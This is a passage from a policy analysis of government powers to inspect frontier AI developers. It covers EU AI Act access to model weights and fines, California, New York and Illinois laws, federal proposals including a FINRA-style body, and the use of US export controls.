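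The Commission says it will decide case by case. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, told MLex that this does not give companies legal certainty, and that the Act would need updating if the exemption turned out to be broad. The answer matters well beyond these accidents, because if the Act does not apply until release, officials can't use it to examine a new model during training or the months when only the developer's staff use it. Those are the periods when an inspector would have most reason to look.

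### A developer that keeps its weights

Suppose a developer with an annual turnover of €40 billion sells a model that the AI Office suspects could help someone design a dangerous virus. The developer has answered questions under Article 91, but its answers rely on its own tests. The Commission wants the weights so that its experts can test what the model can do without its safeguards. The developer refuses, saying that a stolen copy would be worth billions to a rival.

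| Step | What the Commission does | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue (optional) | Discusses the developer's internal tests and safeguards | No limit in the Act |
| Decision requesting access | Consults the AI Board, then names the components it wants, gives its reasons and warns of fines | The Commission sets the deadline and can extend it |
| Opening of proceedings | Starts a case for a fine | A fine must normally come within five years of the refusal |
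| Preliminary findings | Sends its case and, on request, opens its file | At least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages |
| Fine | Up to 3 per cent of €40 billion, or €1.2 billion | Five years to collect it once the decision is final |
| Appeal | Defends the fine before the EU's courts, which may cancel, reduce or increase it | About two months for the developer to sue |

If the Commission gave the developer 30 days to provide access, took 60 days to write its findings, allowed the minimum 21 days for a reply and needed another 90 to decide, it would impose the fine about six and a half months after the request. Developers now release new models every few months, so by then the developer might have replaced the model in dispute.

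After paying the fine, the developer would still have the weights. Article 101 mentions periodic penalty payments in its rules for setting the amount, but does not empower the Commission to impose them on model developers. Officials would have to start again with a new request. They could also request under Article 93 that the developer withdraw the model, and fine it up to another €1.2 billion if it did not.

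The Act sets the same maximum fine for a refusal as for the worst violation inspectors could find, so its fines meet the test that a refusal should be penalized as heavily as that violation. But fines are only part of what the developer could lose.

An innocent developer might refuse access to its weights for fear of theft. If the weights are worth €30 billion to it and it thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that a copy in Brussels would leak, its expected loss is €1.5 billion, more than the maximum fine. If officials instead ran their tests on the developer's own machines and took nothing away, the chance of a leak might fall to 0.5 per cent and the expected loss to €150 million. Letting them in would then be cheaper than refusing. The regulation provides for access to the weights but does not require the developer to hand over a copy, so the Commission could offer on-site testing from the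 start.

But a developer that knew its model was dangerous might well pay the fine and hope that the Commission would not dare to take away a product that European companies depended on. If a fifth of its turnover came from the EU, losing that market would cost it €8 billion a year, and the maximum fine would be less than two months of those sales. Articles 91 to 93 don't require the Commission to assume the worst about a model it can't examine, and such a rule would probably be more effective than a larger fine.

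An American developer might also say that its government would not let it comply. The United States has applied export controls to AI models, and sending weights to Brussels would be an export. The auditors in Shanghai faced the same conflict of laws when American inspectors wanted their files. President Trump already accuses the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, according to Bloomberg, so the Commission would have to expect the disagreement to become a trade dispute.

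The most likely outcome is a bargain in which an honest developer gives the Commission access to the model on the developer's own machines and keeps the only copy. The Commission's powers are strong enough to get that, but probably too weak to get the files of a developer with something serious to hide.

### What three American states can ask for

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue that has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations must publish its safety procedures. It must also send the state's emergency services office summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. It has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The attorney general can sue for up to $1 million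 per violation. The law does not let officials enter a developer's premises, read its logs or test its models.

The reports on internal use are valuable because they cover the months before a release, which the EU's exemption may exclude. But the $1 million penalty for not sending them is small for a company with $40 billion in annual revenue, which takes in that much about every 13 minutes.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, copies much of California's law. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident and face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act also creates an office to oversee developers inside the Department of Financial Services, the regulator that fined Goldman Sachs over leaked bank secrets. The department already employs examiners who can read a large company's internal records and keep them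 confidential, so it is better suited to the job than an agency with no supervisory experience. But its right to examine banks comes from the banking law and does not cover AI developers. Unless the state legislature grants a similar right over developers, the new office will have to rely mainly on what they report.

Illinois's law goes furthest on checking because it requires outside audits, but the first are not due until 2028 and the developers will choose the auditors. A federal challenge could weaken all three laws. In December 2025 President Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to fight state AI laws in court.

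### Federal plans

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress that has not passed, would use licensed private verifiers to check the leading developers, which it identifies by their revenue and spending. It would also let officials issue emergency orders. Tests based on money avoid the weakness in compute thresholds that Jared Kaplan's disclosure about Claude exposed, because a company can't escape them by making each training run smaller. Licensing would discourage verifiers from going easy on a developer, since they could lose their licenses. But if developers could choose their verifier, competition for their business would encourage leniency. The emergency orders would fill a gap in the California and New York laws, which do not let officials stop a release.

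A rival plan copies the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Every firm that deals with the public must join. According to *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026), Thomas proposed the idea in April 2026, Google adopted the structure in June, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for something similar in July. Days later, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a version that would report to the SEC, and that the White House was reviewing it. Nobody has yet created such a body, and Thomas thinks a full version would need an act of Congress.

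In Thomas's design, any company with a model trained with at least 10²⁶ operations would have to join the body. Its models, including those that only its own staff used, would have to pass safety tests before deployment, and examiners would audit its work from the choice of training data onwards. A developer could appeal against a decision to the body's board, then to a government supervisor, then to a federal court. A charge on companies that sell computing power would fund the body, so no single developer could threaten its budget. Staff could earn about $1 million a year, more than Congress would pay civil servants.

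FINRA's rules also show how such a body might obtain access. Member firms must produce records and testimony on demand, and FINRA can suspend or expel those that refuse. A developer that lost the right to deploy its models would lose far more than it would from the EU's maximum fine of 3 per cent of turnover. But in 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA could not expel a broker before the SEC had reviewed the decision, because a private body may not have that much power without supervision. An AI body would likewise have to wait for government review before expelling a developer.

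The danger is that the industry would write rules to suit itself. Thomas wants independent members to outnumber industry members on the board by two or three. FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry. Thomas also wants the government supervisor to set the membership threshold, since existing members could set it to their own advantage. These safeguards are reasonable, but independent members would need the industry members' support to take their seats, so the industry could veto them.

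In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing, and evaluators placed inside the leading companies. Under it, the government could block a risky training run, and developers might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. The plan remains a proposal. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called it "regulatory capture", meaning that Anthropic would be using regulation to protect its own position.

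Sacks has a point about cost, because a large company can afford an evaluation team more easily than a new rival can. But a power to block training runs would most affect the company furthest ahead, and so would a waiting period, because competitors could use it to catch up. Smaller rivals would have little to complain about if the law set a threshold that only a few large companies met, but requiring everybody to hold a licence would support Sacks's charge.

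### Export controls as a substitute

Thomas recounts that in June 2026 the Commerce Department placed export controls on Fable 5, a model Anthropic had just released, and the company had to switch it off temporarily. The White House then put similar pressure on OpenAI. Informal negotiations ended both restrictions within weeks.

Export law can apply to a model running in an American data centre because letting a foreign citizen use controlled technology can count as exporting it to that person's country, even inside the United States. A company with foreign customers and foreign engineers may be unable to separate them quickly from everyone else, so it may find it simplest to switch the model off. The government can impose export controls without first consulting the public, and Congress has exempted most export decisions from ordinary court review.

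This makes export controls much faster than anything the European Commission can do. But they are a poor way to inspect a company, because officials get no right to enter a building, read a log or question an engineer, and have to bargain for whatever they want to see. The voluntary testing framework that the White House set up on 2 June rests on the same threat.

Thomas describes the government's action as episodic and reactive, and thinks that neither the developers nor, by July, the government believed it was working. The main fault is the lack of published criteria. When the Nuclear Regulatory Commission grades a violation, the company can look up published examples to see why. A developer that faces an export control cannot tell in advance which ability will trigger one, what it has to fix, or whether a competitor would get the same treatment. It may decide that the safest course is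 to keep officials friendly, which would not in itself make its models safe. Officials with this much discretion could also use it to punish a company for its politics.

The government needed some way to act that month, and no AI law gave it one. The Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president direct industry for national defence, might have let it gather information. The Biden administration used the act in 2023 to make developers report their largest training runs, but President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. Thomas suggests using the act now to protect a voluntary version of the FINRA plan from antitrust law. But most of the act expires unless Congress keeps renewing it, and the president can drop a requirement as easily as impose one.

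| Jurisdiction | What officials can demand | Secrecy | Sanction for refusal | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, for models | Documents, code, weights and the access employees have | Officials must protect trade secrets and source code | Fine of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Only requests for information so far |
| EU, for AI systems | Entry to premises in the EU, copies of records, answers from staff | The same duty, but the AI Office publishes its decisions | Up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day, and fines | No publicly known inspection |
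| Britain | Whatever a developer agrees to | Set by agreement | None | The AI Security Institute tests models regularly |
| California | Incident reports and summaries of internal risk assessments | Reports are exempt from public records requests | Up to $1 million per violation | In force since January |
| New York | Incident reports within 72 hours | Developers may redact trade secrets from what they publish | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Starts in January 2027 |
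| Illinois | Published safety procedures and an outside audit | The developer hires the auditor | No official inspection to refuse | Audits start in January 2028 |
| US export controls | Nothing directly; officials bargain for access | Export law protects companies' information | The developer may have to disable the model | Used in June, then lifted |
| US federal proposals | Checks by licensed verifiers or an industry body | Undecided | Emergency orders, suspension or fines, depending on the plan | None has become law |
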